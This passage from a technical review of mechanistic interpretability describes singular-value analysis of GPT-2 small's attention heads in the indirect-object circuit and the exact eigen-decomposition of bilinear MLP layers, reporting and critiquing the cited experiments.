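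‖W_OV^T Ω‖ / (‖W_OV‖ ‖Ω‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. On whole matrices it was too noisy to use. Heads that work together in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random heads.

Merullo and colleagues then computed the score for one singular pair of the earlier head at a time. The formula reduces to ‖Ω^T u_k‖ / ‖Ω‖, where u_k is the direction the pair writes. The pair's singular value cancels, so a weak pair can score highly if the later head reads its direction strongly. In each S-inhibition head, one pair stood out. With name mover 9.9, the highest-scoring pair in head 8.6 was five standard deviations above that head's average. The S-inhibition heads' OV matrices read duplicate token head 3.0 mainly through two of its pairs. Merullo and colleagues also tested whether previous-token heads write into the keys of induction heads (heads that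 continue a repeated sequence), but found no such channel.

To test the channels, they set one singular value to zero and ran the edited model on IOI prompts. They measured how much more head 9.9 attended to the indirect object than to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the highest-scoring pair from one S-inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although deleting it from head 7.3 had little effect. A 7–14% reduction is sizeable for a rank-1 piece of one head, especially since several heads carry the same signal.

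They also replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction written by its best pair. Large multiples of one sign made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and large multiples of the other sign made it attend less to the second. This happened whichever name was the subject, so the direction encodes a name's position in the sentence rather than the name itself. Other pairs and randomly chosen heads did not have the same effect.

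An intervention on a subspace can change the output by a route the model does not normally use, which researchers call the subspace illusion. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues copied the values along their S-inhibition directions from one prompt to a minimally different one. This removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the correct name and switched its choice on 35% of the prompts. The corresponding figures were −8% and 0% for a baseline from earlier work, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a single direction optimised for this purpose. The weight-derived directions came fairly close to the optimised one without being fitted to the task.

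### A list-recall failure

Merullo and colleagues linked the S-inhibition channel to a weakness in GPT-2 small. In their Laundry List task, a prompt names N objects, then repeats all but one in shuffled order, and the model must supply the missing one. They made 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20. The model does worse as the list grows and tends to name the last object whether or not it is missing.

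On these prompts, the S-inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects, and the name mover then avoided them. Scaling a single channel could direct head 9.9 only to the first or last object, so Merullo and colleagues varied the three strongest channels together. They tried all 9,261 combinations of values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10 and recorded which object received the most attention. The three-dimensional space split into regions, one for each position in the list. The regions narrowed as the list grew and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

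Merullo and colleagues then set the three channels to values from the region for the correct object. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects and reached about 51% with eight, roughly what the unedited model achieves with four. This shows that the channels can steer retrieval and that part of the original error comes from how the model sets them. Poor settings cannot be the only cause, because the edited model still failed on about half of the eight-object prompts. The edit uses the position of the correct answer, so it does not improve the model's ability to work out which object is missing.

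This analysis began with heads whose roles Wang and colleagues had already worked out. Merullo and colleagues also report recovering almost the full IOI circuit from weights alone, but they did so by following pathways from known pairs of heads. Their composition score for queries and keys requires a single fixed QK matrix, which models with rotary position encoding do not have.

### Tracing the IOI circuit

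A channel in the weights may carry no signal on a given prompt, so Franco and Crovella choose which singular vectors to follow separately for each prompt. The residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so each output contributes a separate term to r^T u_k. The same holds for the key.

Their 2024 method starts from a firing head and finds its signal pairs. For each earlier head, it projects the head's output at the query token onto the vectors u_k, weights each result by √σ_k, and adds them up. It does the same at the key token with the vectors v_k. The square root splits each pair's strength equally between the two tokens. The method keeps the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total, then repeats the procedure from each head in that set that is also firing. It ignores attention to the first token, which heads tend to attend to when they have nothing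 to move.

Without the singular vectors, a large share of the earlier heads appeared to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0. Using them greatly reduced the number of candidates. Head 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and heads 7.3 and 7.9 also stood out for 9.9. All three belong to the S-inhibition group that Wang and colleagues found by replacing activations.

Franco and Crovella traced all 256 prompts, starting from name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. When they kept only connections that appeared more than 170 times, 21 heads remained. These included 11 of the 16 heads in the published circuit that the trace could reach, for a precision of 0.52 (11/21) and a recall of 0.69 (11/16). The other ten heads are not necessarily mistakes, because the published circuit may be incomplete. One new finding in the fuller trace was head 2.8, which attends to the verb and feeds heads 4.11 and 8.6.

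Franco and Crovella tested connections between heads by editing the signal. They projected an earlier head's output onto the later head's signal directions, then either subtracted the projection from the residual stream or added a second copy. Subtracting it lowered the logit difference between the two names for almost all the connections they tested, and adding it generally raised the difference. The edits were tiny. Those made only at the later head's input generally left the residual stream vector with a cosine similarity above 0.999 to the original.

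As a control, they edited an equal number of singular directions chosen at random from outside the signal. This supports the selection rule, but it cannot show that singular vectors are better than another basis, because the random directions are singular vectors too. They also came from outside the signal, so one would expect them to matter less to this head.

For certain connections into head 9.6, removing the signal lowered the head's attention score as expected, but the model's answers surprisingly improved. An effect on attention is therefore not enough to predict the effect on output, especially in a circuit with backup heads.

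Franco and Crovella also say that the noise rule is probably too permissive and that the trace leaves out MLP layers and negative terms. The negative terms appeared to help determine when a head does not fire.

### Relative attention

Decomposing the raw score has another problem, which is that softmax cancels any amount added equally to every key's score, as it does with two of the bias terms. Suppose a fifth pair in the earlier example adds 20 to every key's score. The score on the chosen key rises from 34.7 to 54.7, and under the noise rule the fifth pair is part of the signal, but it doesn't affect where the head attends.

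Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, replaced the heuristic with a stricter method. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, a poster on this work, define the quantity it decomposes. The relative attention c on a key is its score minus the mean score of the other keys available to the query. If s̄ is the mean of the other key vectors, then

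c = r^T Ω s − r^T Ω s̄ = Σ_k (r^T u_k) σ_k (v_k^T (s − s̄)).

A pair now contributes only if the chosen key differs along v_k from the average of the other keys. The fifth pair drops out, as do the bias terms that are the same for every key.

Relative attention also limits the attention weight. With n keys and GPT-2 small's division by 8, the convexity of the exponential function gives

attention weight ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−c/8)).

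If c is zero or negative, the weight is at most 1/n, the key's weight under uniform attention. So a key with a weight above 1/n has positive relative attention, the property Franco and Crovella rely on.

When there are more than two keys, a key can have positive relative attention and still receive little attention. Suppose the scores after division by 8 are 0 for the key of interest and 10 and −20 for two others. Relative attention on the first key is positive because the others average −5, but the key scoring 10 receives nearly all the attention. Relative attention is a linear substitute for softmax, so it can be divided exactly among singular pairs and earlier components.

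### Signals that cause attention

Franco and Crovella's 2025 method starts from a pair of tokens where a head attends from one to the other. It looks for the smallest subspace and the smallest set of earlier components such that, if those components had not written to that subspace, the attention would not have occurred. There are infinitely many possible subspaces, so the method uses SVD to narrow the search. It selects the smallest set of singular pairs whose terms add up to the full relative attention, then distributes that amount among the earlier components and keeps the smallest set of components that accounts for it.

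Removing the selected terms is mathematically guaranteed to leave a relative attention of zero or less, so the weight cannot exceed the uniform share. This guarantee does not cover the model's answer, so Franco and Crovella also edited the signals and measured task performance. Editing these low-dimensional signals changed performance but barely changed the stream vectors. The circuits they found performed about as well as the first published circuit for each task and model they tested. The method finds a circuit for an individual prompt in one forward pass, without altered prompts, activation replacement or sparse autoencoders.

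Franco and Crovella also used the method to find what they call control signals, which produce attention sinks. A sink is a token, often the first in the prompt, that takes up a head's attention when the head has nothing useful to copy. On IOI, the control signals were in the key token's vector in GPT-2 small and in the query token's vector in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The 2024 trace could not have found these signals at the first token, because it skipped attention to that token. Franco and Crovella interpret the results as evidence that heads coordinate extensively across the model.

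A later refinement, ACC++, traces each attention decision back to token embeddings, earlier heads and MLP layers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that ACC++ circuits are much less noisy and account for attention just as well, so the earlier circuits probably included some unnecessary components. The paper also reports that many of the signals can be described briefly in ordinary language.

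### Learning which directions a task needs

Tracing selects directions one attention decision at a time. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) instead selects directions throughout GPT-2 small at once, by testing how many can be removed while the model still behaves the same on a task.

Ahmad and colleagues first put the biases into the matrices by adding a constant coordinate to each input, as Franco and Crovella did for Ω. The augmented QK matrix still has rank 64. The augmented OV matrix includes the value bias and an equal share of the layer's output bias, which raises its rank to 65. An MLP layer has a nonlinear function between its two weight matrices, so they decompose each matrix separately.

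Each singular pair k then gets a mask value m_k between 0 and 1. In the OV and MLP matrices, m_k mixes two inputs. One is x, the current input, and the other is x′, the corresponding input from a run on a slightly altered prompt that should have a different answer. Vectors are rows in their notation, and the output is

Σ_k (m_k x + (1 − m_k) x′) σ_k u_k v_k^T.

A mask value of 1 leaves the pair unchanged, and a value of 0 gives it the input from the altered prompt. The pair's output is still similar to normal, so later layers don't receive unusual inputs.

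For QK matrices, the mask multiplies σ_k, so a value of 0 deletes the pair. Ahmad and colleagues treat these matrices differently because one softmax normalises all of a head's scores. Adding scores from the altered prompt would combine two incompatible patterns of attention. The two prompts also have similar wording, so a pair may give nearly the same score on both. Training could then push the pair's mask value to zero even if the head depends on that score.

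Ahmad and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train the masks to minimise

KL(p ‖ p_M) + λ Σ_k m_k.

Here p is the original model's distribution over next tokens and p_M is the masked model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they match. The second term is an L1 penalty, which increases the loss for every retained direction. The value of λ is 0.00015.

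They ran this on IOI and two other tasks. In the gender pronoun task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he" or "she". In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with two digits that make a later year. Ahmad and colleagues count a direction as kept if its mask value is above 0.01:

| Task | Directions kept (%) | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / original | Exact match |
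|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7 | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2 | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Greater-than | 4.8 | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |

The pronoun result is close to the original model's, while IOI loses nine percentage points of accuracy. An exact match of 0.33 on greater-than is hard to reconcile with the claim that the effect on performance is minimal. Many years are correct in this task, so a changed answer may still be right, but we can't tell how often without an accuracy figure. Ahmad and colleagues also report that the learned selection has substantially lower KL divergence than selecting directions at random or by singular value.

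The OV and MLP masks identify directions that differ between the two prompts in a way that affects the answer. A direction with a mask value of zero still supplies a value from a nearly identical prompt, so directions that carry grammar or general context can be masked and still contribute what they normally do. The model therefore uses more than 9% of its directions.

### What the selected directions do

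Ahmad and colleagues interpreted the first, seventh and 28th QK directions in head 9.6, a name mover. The first gives a very high score to the first token of the sequence, whatever the task. This may be the attention sink behaviour that Franco and Crovella traced, and it would help explain why a head's top singular vector can reveal so little about content. The seventh separates people from actions, with average scores of +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th gives high scores to names, and often scores a name's first mention higher than its second.

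Other interpretations have less support. The 20th direction of head 10.0 gives the indirect object a higher score in about 54–59% of cases, which Ahmad and colleagues describe as a partial bias towards the correct answer. If the comparison is between two names, guessing would give 50%. They acknowledge that some directions remain hard to interpret. Most of head 9.6 is also unexplained, since only three of its 64 directions are readable.

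The pronoun directions are a better test, because their effect on the vocabulary is easy to check. Several OV directions write towards "he" or "she". Head 11.7 has one that writes towards feminine words with a singular value of 22.07, but its mask value is almost zero. It is about equally active on masculine and feminine prompts (0.755 and 0.774), so it does not help the model distinguish them. Judged by its vocabulary list alone, it would look like one of the most important directions for the task.

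To test causation, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activity of the pronoun directions with their average activity on prompts of the opposite gender, and added the resulting change to the final stream vector. This switched 83.5% of the model's "he" answers to "she" but only 4.7% of its "she" answers to "he". Doubling the change raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and at five times its original strength both were 100%. The switch was therefore perfect in both directions only after amplification, although they describe it as perfect without that qualification.

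The amplified results give little evidence about how the model normally works, because a large enough push along a direction that raises the logit of "she" will lift it above that of "he". At natural strength, the edit shows that these directions account for much of the model's choice of "he", but it leaves most of the choice of "she" intact.

### Model parts or a sufficient subset

A successful mask shows that the selected directions are enough to approximate the model's behaviour on one task. Some evidence suggests that these directions also correspond to parts the model uses. Ahmad and colleagues trained the masks without using information about which heads belonged to the IOI circuit, but the average QK mask values were highest in the name movers, the backup name movers and a related group that works against them. Wang and colleagues had identified these heads by a different method.

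The greater-than results suggest the opposite. In head 6.9, the seventh direction gives its highest score to the key year token on 83.3% of prompts, with an average score of 4.3. The 20th does so on 66.7%, with an average of 4.9. The two directions appear to have similar functions, but the mask value is 0.99 for the 20th and below 0.00001 for the seventh. They may differ in ways the averages don't show. But if they are redundant, dropping one lowers the L1 penalty, even though the unmasked model uses both.

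Ahmad and colleagues say that treating singular directions as causally relevant subroutines lacks formal justification, and that important computation may be spread over weaker directions. The mask can only rescale fixed singular vectors, so it cannot find a part that lies at an angle to them. It also finds only directions that matter on the chosen dataset. They consider separating causal roles from correlation an open problem and suggest activation patching as a next step.

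A useful further experiment would be to train the masks several times from different starting values and check whether they select the same directions. Another would be to delete the selected directions and keep the rest. If the model still performed the task, the selected directions would be sufficient but not necessary.

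## Bilinear layers, whose weights decompose exactly

SVD has explained less about MLP layers than about attention heads, partly because a nonlinear function sits between an MLP's two weight matrices. Sharkey proposed studying bilinear layers, which leave that function out. Their weights fully describe how pairs of inputs combine, and linear algebra can decompose that description exactly.

### What the activation function hides

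Sharkey starts by rewriting an ordinary MLP. With a ReLU, the hidden activations are m(x) ⊙ Wx, where m(x) is 1 for each hidden unit with a positive input and 0 for the rest. This "modifier" selects the rows of W that count for a given input. But finding m(x) requires computing Wx and checking which entries are positive, so the rewriting explains nothing. In a bilinear layer, (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), the modifier is Wx, which is a linear function of the input.

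This makes it much easier to study how features interact. If the input is a sum of features, x = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …, the layer's output along a chosen direction is

x^T Q x = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (d_i^T Q d_j).

In a bilinear layer, each pair of features has a fixed interaction, d_i^T Q d_j, whatever other features are present. ReLU layers lack this property. Suppose a ReLU unit adds features 1 and 2 and subtracts feature 3, where each feature is 0 or 1. When feature 3 is absent, features 1 and 2 each raise the output by 1 regardless of the other, so they do not interact. When feature 3 is present, either one alone gives 0 but both together give 1. An analyst therefore cannot determine how features 1 and 2 interact without knowing feature 3. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the problem geometrically, as a ReLU network cutting its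 input space into polytopes and applying a different affine map in each one.

Sharkey also used the pairwise form to extend Elhage and colleagues' analysis of attention-only models. In a one-layer transformer, the MLP's input is the token embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Multiplying out the two projections gives terms that pair the embedding with itself, the embedding with a head's output, and one head's output with another's. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) used these terms to look for skip-trigrams in a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When they looked at predictions of a quotation mark, 99 of the 100 largest weights for one head connected a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" with a following comma or colon.

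More broadly, Sharkey hoped that researchers could understand an enormous number of features by understanding how a layer constructs them from a smaller set, just as they can understand a program without listing all its possible runs. He called this part of the note speculative and left it for experiments to test.

Using bilinear layers seems to worsen performance only slightly. Sharkey cites experiments by Noam Shazeer, at about 120 million parameters, in which bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU. SwiGLU is common in current models and differs from a bilinear layer only in that it passes one of the two projections through a smooth activation function. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear and SwiGLU layers in six-layer models of roughly 30 million parameters. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 for the bilinear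 model and 1.321 for the SwiGLU model. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336, respectively. Fine-tuning can also turn an existing SwiGLU model into a bilinear one, with some increase in loss. These models are all small by current standards, so the effect on performance at the largest scales is uncertain.

### From a tensor to one matrix

A bilinear layer's weights form a three-way array, the bilinear tensor, with entries

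b_aij = w_ai v_aj,

where a indexes the hidden units and i and j index the input coordinates. Hidden unit a outputs the sum of b_aij x_i x_j over all i and j. A further matrix P maps the hidden units back to the residual stream, and Pearce and colleagues usually multiply it into the tensor, so that a then indexes the output coordinates. In their six-layer language model, the stream has 512 dimensions and the tensor has 512³, or about 134 million, entries. The layer itself has only about 3.1 million weights, so the tensor is highly redundant and serves mainly as a way to organise the analysis.

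To study one output direction u, an analyst contracts the tensor with it, which means taking a weighted sum over the output index:

Q_ij = Σ_a u_a b_aij.

The result is a 512 by 512 interaction matrix Q. Its antisymmetric part has no effect on the output, so we can take Q to be symmetric and use its eigendecomposition to write the output along the direction u as a sum of terms λ_i (e_i · x)². The full sum equals the layer's output along u for every input, whereas an SAE leaves a reconstruction error.

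Squaring makes the sign of an eigenvector arbitrary, but not the sign of its eigenvalue. If an eigenvector has positive entries on one group of pixels and negative entries on another, an image that is bright in only one group gives a large term. An image that is bright in both gives a small one, because the contributions cancel before squaring. Pearce and colleagues compare this to XOR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

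A bilinear layer without biases is purely quadratic. Doubling its input multiplies the output by four, so the layer cannot represent a simple linear relationship. Adding biases b and c gives

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = Wx ⊙ Vx + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c,

which has a quadratic, a linear and a constant part. As with attention heads, appending a constant coordinate to x puts all three into one matrix. Pearce and colleagues mostly trained without biases because leaving them out did not hurt performance.

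### Choosing a decomposition

Which method to use depends on the features an analyst already has. An analyst with dictionaries of features for both the inputs and the outputs, such as those from SAEs, doesn't need a decomposition. The interaction between input features d_b and d_c for a given output feature is d_b^T Q d_c, where Q is the tensor contracted with the output SAE's encoder direction for that feature, which is used to compute the feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues' dictionaries for the six-layer model have 2,048 features, which gives about 2.1 million distinct pairs for every output feature. But only 30 input features are active on any one token, and these form 465 pairs, including each feature paired with itself.

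If the analyst knows only which outputs matter, the eigendecomposition finds the input directions that drive them. The output direction could be the unembedding vector of a digit or a word. *Bilinear Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) points out that subtracting one interaction matrix from another leaves a symmetric matrix, so the output direction could also be the difference between two outputs. Using the difference helps when studying why a model scores one answer above another.

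When there are no features on either side of the layer, Pearce and colleagues use a form of higher-order SVD, which Sharkey had suggested. They flatten the two input indices into one, turning the tensor into a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of input coordinates. An ordinary SVD of this matrix pairs each output direction with an interaction matrix, which has its own eigenvectors.

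Pearce and colleagues tried this on a model that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The strongest output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The next separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Weaker directions were harder to describe, and they concluded that for MNIST the results were not much more interpretable than those from decomposing one digit at a time. They expect the method to become more useful, but also to require more computation, as the number of outputs grows.

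Using singular vectors or eigenvectors is still a choice of basis. Sharkey pointed out that the largest directions in a layer's activity depend on its inputs as well as its weights, so the singular vectors of V alone may not match them. He suggested that statistically independent directions in the activations might work better. The decomposition is exact in any complete basis, so we cannot infer from its exactness which basis the model uses.

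### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Most of the evidence comes from small image models. Pearce and colleagues' classifier maps 784 pixels to 512 dimensions, applies one bilinear layer and produces ten scores. They contracted the layer's tensor with each digit's unembedding vector, computed the eigenvectors of each resulting matrix and used the embedding weights to display these eigenvectors as images.

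Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were far from zero. For the digit 5, the eigenvectors with the two largest positive eigenvalues detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom segment. The eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues mostly detected signs that an image is not a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures, the top eigenvectors detected edges such as the gap between trouser legs.

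The negative terms can decide the answer. One badly drawn 5 produced about equal positive evidence for 5, 6 and 8 but much less negative evidence for 5, so the model classified it correctly. In the earlier paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The most negative eigenvector detected a horizontal line across the middle, which a 4 has and a 1 does not, so they expect it to cancel this false evidence. An analyst who looked only at the top eigenvector and its top images would misread the model.

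Different training runs tend to produce the same patterns. Across five runs for each model size, the top eigenvectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the size. The earlier paper also compared models of different sizes, and even a 30-dimensional model's top eigenvectors had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6 with those of a 300-dimensional one. Random directions in 784 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, but they are a weak baseline because any two images of the same digit share many pixels. A stronger baseline would use directions obtained by a simpler method, such as averaging the training images of each digit.

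Both papers also tested the small terms, and their results show that most of the layer's eigenvectors are unnecessary for this task. Keeping only ten of the 300 eigenvectors per digit lowered the earlier model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Pearce and colleagues later reported a loss of 0.01% with a handful of eigenvectors, but the axis of their plot stops at 0.1%, so the earlier figure is more reliable.

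### Noise and overfitting

In models trained without regularisation, the eigenvectors are less clean and put a lot of weight on particular pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. An analyst can see this overfitting directly in the weights. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removed the overfitting and gave eigenvectors that looked more like digits. Test accuracy rose from 97.6% without noise to 98.1% with moderate noise, and fell to 97.2% at the highest noise level.

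Other common techniques helped less. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, had no apparent effect. Shifting the training images smoothed the overfitted patches without removing them and produced several eigenvectors that detect the same pattern in different places. Since models with similar accuracy can have such different eigenvectors, how readable the weights are depends partly on how the model was trained.

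Pearce and colleagues claim in their main text that noise lowers the rank, which would mean fewer important eigenvectors. But in their appendix, where they measure this, they report that noise increases the number of important eigenvectors and that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduces it. The measurement should count for more than the claim. If it is right, noise makes each pattern easier to interpret but increases the number of patterns to interpret.

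### A task with a known answer

Whether an eigenvector looks meaningful is subjective, so Pearce and colleagues also used a task whose rule they knew. It came from a challenge set by Stephen Casper, who trained a network to label MNIST images with a hidden rule and asked others to find it. The label was "true" if an image closely resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or the same picture with light and dark swapped. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn had solved the original challenge by combining several methods, using the data and a hint.

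Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and decomposed the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs. The largest eigenvalue was 0.19, and the next largest in magnitude was −0.04. The top eigenvector showed the target picture, with positive weights on the strokes and negative weights elsewhere, and could perform the task by itself. The remaining eigenvectors seemed to fit details of the training set, and they disappeared with stronger regularisation.

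This is good evidence that the method can recover a rule from weights, but the rule suits a bilinear layer unusually well. The target has a large positive dot product with the eigenvector and the complement has a large negative one, so a single squared term detects both. Squared terms handle only one part of the rule badly, the threshold for "closely", and the model needed biases to learn it. A rule involving three unrelated pictures would need more terms, and the eigenvectors might mix the pictures. The method also cannot analyse Casper's original network, which was not bilinear.

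### Adversarial masks built from weights

If the eigenvectors describe what the model computes, we should also be able to use them to fool it. Pearce and colleagues used them to build masks, which are patterns added to an image to make the model classify it as a different digit. They did this without training anything or running the model.

An eigenvector would not be a very selective mask, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. The masks therefore come from the pseudoinverse of a set of ten top positive eigenvectors. Each mask has a dot product of 1 with its own eigenvector and 0 with the other nine. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), for example, the mask for the first is (1, −1.33), since its dot product with the second is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. This mask points in quite a different direction from (1, 0), which helps explain why the mask for a 3 does not look like a 3.

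Adding these masks lowered accuracy significantly more than adding the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and made the model answer "3" more often. This held even for a model trained with noise. Some success was inevitable, because a large enough push along a positive eigenvector must raise the corresponding digit's score. But the experiment still provides some causal evidence, because the algebra does not guarantee that the other nine scores will stay lower.

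A second set of masks is a more convincing use of the method because it targets a weakness that ordinary test images would rarely expose. In a model trained without noise, the eigenvectors, which are computed from the weights, had shown overfitting at the edges of the image. Pearce and colleagues built masks that changed only edge pixels active in fewer than 1% of images, and these masks also caused misclassifications.

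### A circuit for "not good"

Pearce and colleagues' best example from a language model is a circuit that handles negation. They trained a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters on TinyStories and trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers.

Two output features in layer 4 respond to words such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The not-good feature raises the probability of "good", "safe" and "nice", while the not-bad feature raises the probability of "bad", "hurt" and "sad". The two features point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.975. The not-good feature activates, for example, on a story in which Lily's mother tells her to keep away from a ladder "because it was not safe". The story's danger on its own favours negative words, but a positive word fits after "not".

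The interactions for the not-good feature resemble an AND gate. Input features for negative sentiment interact strongly with input features for negation, but neither kind interacts much with itself, so the output is large only when both are present. We can work out what the eigenvectors of such a gate should look like. Let s and n be perpendicular unit vectors for negative sentiment and negation, and let

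Q = c (s n^T + n s^T), so that x^T Q x = 2c (s · x)(n · x).

The eigenvectors are (s + n)/√2, with eigenvalue c, and (s − n)/√2, with eigenvalue −c. An input with sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors equally, and their contributions cancel. An input with equal amounts of s and n activates only the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue.

The measured eigenvalues closely match this pattern, with two far from the rest at 0.62 and −0.66. When Pearce and colleagues projected the input features onto the two eigenvectors, the sentiment and negation features formed separate clusters, consistent with the AND gate. The weights therefore show how the layer combines two features, which a list of active SAE features would not.

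The fit to the feature's actual behaviour is looser. The activation predicted from only the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the real one, or 0.76 where the feature was active, so a linear fit explains about 44% and 58% of the variation, respectively. The layer's other eigenvectors must account for much of the rest. Pearce and colleagues describe the circuit as cherry-picked, so it shows that the method can find a clear mechanism but not how often it does. They did not edit the model to test the circuit. A direct test would be to delete the two eigenvector terms and check whether the model still predicts "safe" after "not".

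### How many eigenvectors a feature needs

Pearce and colleagues approximated many SAE output features in three bilinear transformers: the six-layer TinyStories model and two models trained on web text, with 12 and 16 layers (162 and 335 million parameters). The features came from a layer about two thirds of the way through each model. Approximations using one eigenvector per feature had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the feature's real activation. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. Among nine randomly chosen features in the largest model, the correlations with two eigenvectors ranged from 0.46 to 0.96.

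This is encouraging, since each interaction matrix has hundreds of eigenvectors. But the correlations cover only the tokens on which a feature is active. In the TinyStories model, 30 of 2,048 features are active on each token, so an average feature is inactive on about 98.5% of tokens. The approximation could be large on many of these without lowering the correlation. Pearce and colleagues exclude them because noise dominates the values there, which is reasonable for studying strong activations. However, predicting when a feature will be active also requires knowing how often the approximation wrongly predicts that it is.

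The results also depend heavily on how long the SAE trained. In the largest model, Pearce and colleagues trained five SAEs with larger dictionaries on the same layer, each for twice as long as the last:

| Relative training length | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation with two eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
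| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Reconstruction barely improved, but the correlation more than tripled. The transformer's weights were the same throughout, so the low rank depends on both the layer and the SAE's output directions. An optimistic interpretation is that longer training brings the SAE's features closer to the directions the layer actually computes, and that this is visible in the eigenvectors but not in the usual measures. If so, the correlation could serve as a test of SAE quality, but a poor fit would be hard to interpret because either a complicated computation or an undertrained SAE could cause it.

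### Where the output directions come from

In the image models, the output directions are the unembedding vectors, which are part of the weights. Pearce and colleagues also applied this approach to the word "swim" in a one-layer language model, subtracting the average unembedding of other verbs to remove grammatical patterns that all verbs share. One positive eigenvector responded to aquatic animals as subjects, and a negative one responded to water that people don't swim in, such as rain and puddles.

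In a deeper model, a middle layer writes to many later components, so the unembedding may not give the right directions for analyzing its output. Pearce and colleagues instead take the directions from SAEs, which need data to train. Decomposing each matrix still requires only weights, but the choice of matrix depends on the SAE's training data, and a feature missing from that data will probably be missing from the analysis too. This weakens one of the main advantages of reading weights, that the results do not depend on a dataset.

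Bilinear layers can avoid this in networks made only of MLPs. Each eigenvector of the last layer can serve as the output direction for the layer before it, and so on back to the input. Pearce and colleagues did this for a two-layer MNIST model. For the digit 6, the branch under the main positive eigenvalue contained sharp strokes specific to a 6, and the branch under the main negative one contained vague shapes resembling a 6. They suggest that the negative branch helps the model reject digits that only roughly resemble a 6. But each added layer multiplies the number of first-layer eigenvectors by the model's width. With a width of 300, a two-layer model has 90,000 for each digit and a three-layer model has 27 million, so Pearce and colleagues do not expect the method to scale without improvements.

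### Perpendicular eigenvectors and mixed meanings

The eigenvectors for one output direction must be perpendicular, but the features that the layer responds to may not be. Suppose an output detects two features independently, with unit vectors d_1 and d_2 whose cosine is 0.5:

x^T Q x = (d_1 · x)² + (d_2 · x)².

The eigenvectors point along d_1 + d_2 and d_1 − d_2, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5, so neither is one of the features. An analyst would see one direction that responds to both features together and another that compares them, and might interpret each as a single concept. If d_1 and d_2 were perpendicular, the two eigenvalues would be equal and any rotation of the eigenvectors within their plane would also give eigenvectors. The negation circuit's eigenvectors are also mixed, since each combines sentiment with negation. The circuit became interpretable only after Pearce and colleagues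 projected SAE features onto the eigenvectors.

Pearce and colleagues also found eigenvectors with several meanings. The strongest positive eigenvector for "swim" responded both to phrases like "love to", which can precede a verb, and to phrases about putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit". In the image model, the positive and negative parts of one eigenvector for the digit 1 matched 1s with different slopes. They expect more mixing in large language models, because features that rarely occur together can share an eigenvector without causing many errors. They suggest applying sparse dictionary learning to the bilinear tensor itself, which would remove the requirement that directions be perpendicular.

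Later work on bilinear autoencoders, which describe a model's activations with quadratic features, also suggests looking beyond individual directions. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) warns that methods based purely on low rank can miss much of the structure in neural representations, which typically span all the available dimensions. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that structures of more than one dimension are common in language model activations, and that the subspace its autoencoders recover is stable even though the individual directions differ. Both papers study activations, so their results may not carry over to a layer's weights. But in the example of d_1 and d_2, the eigenvectors likewise span the same plane as the two features, even though neither eigenvector matches a feature.

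## Transformers built entirely from bilinear parts

Some researchers argue that exact analysis can cover a whole transformer, even though tracing eigenvectors back through a stack of bilinear layers produces far too many to read. A bilinear layer's output is a quadratic function of its input, so a stack of these layers computes a polynomial, which a finite list of coefficients determines completely. Residual connections only add vectors, so the result is still a polynomial. Softmax attention is not a polynomial, but if a model uses attention that is, its weights describe its response to every possible input in a form that linear algebra can handle.

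### Attention without softmax

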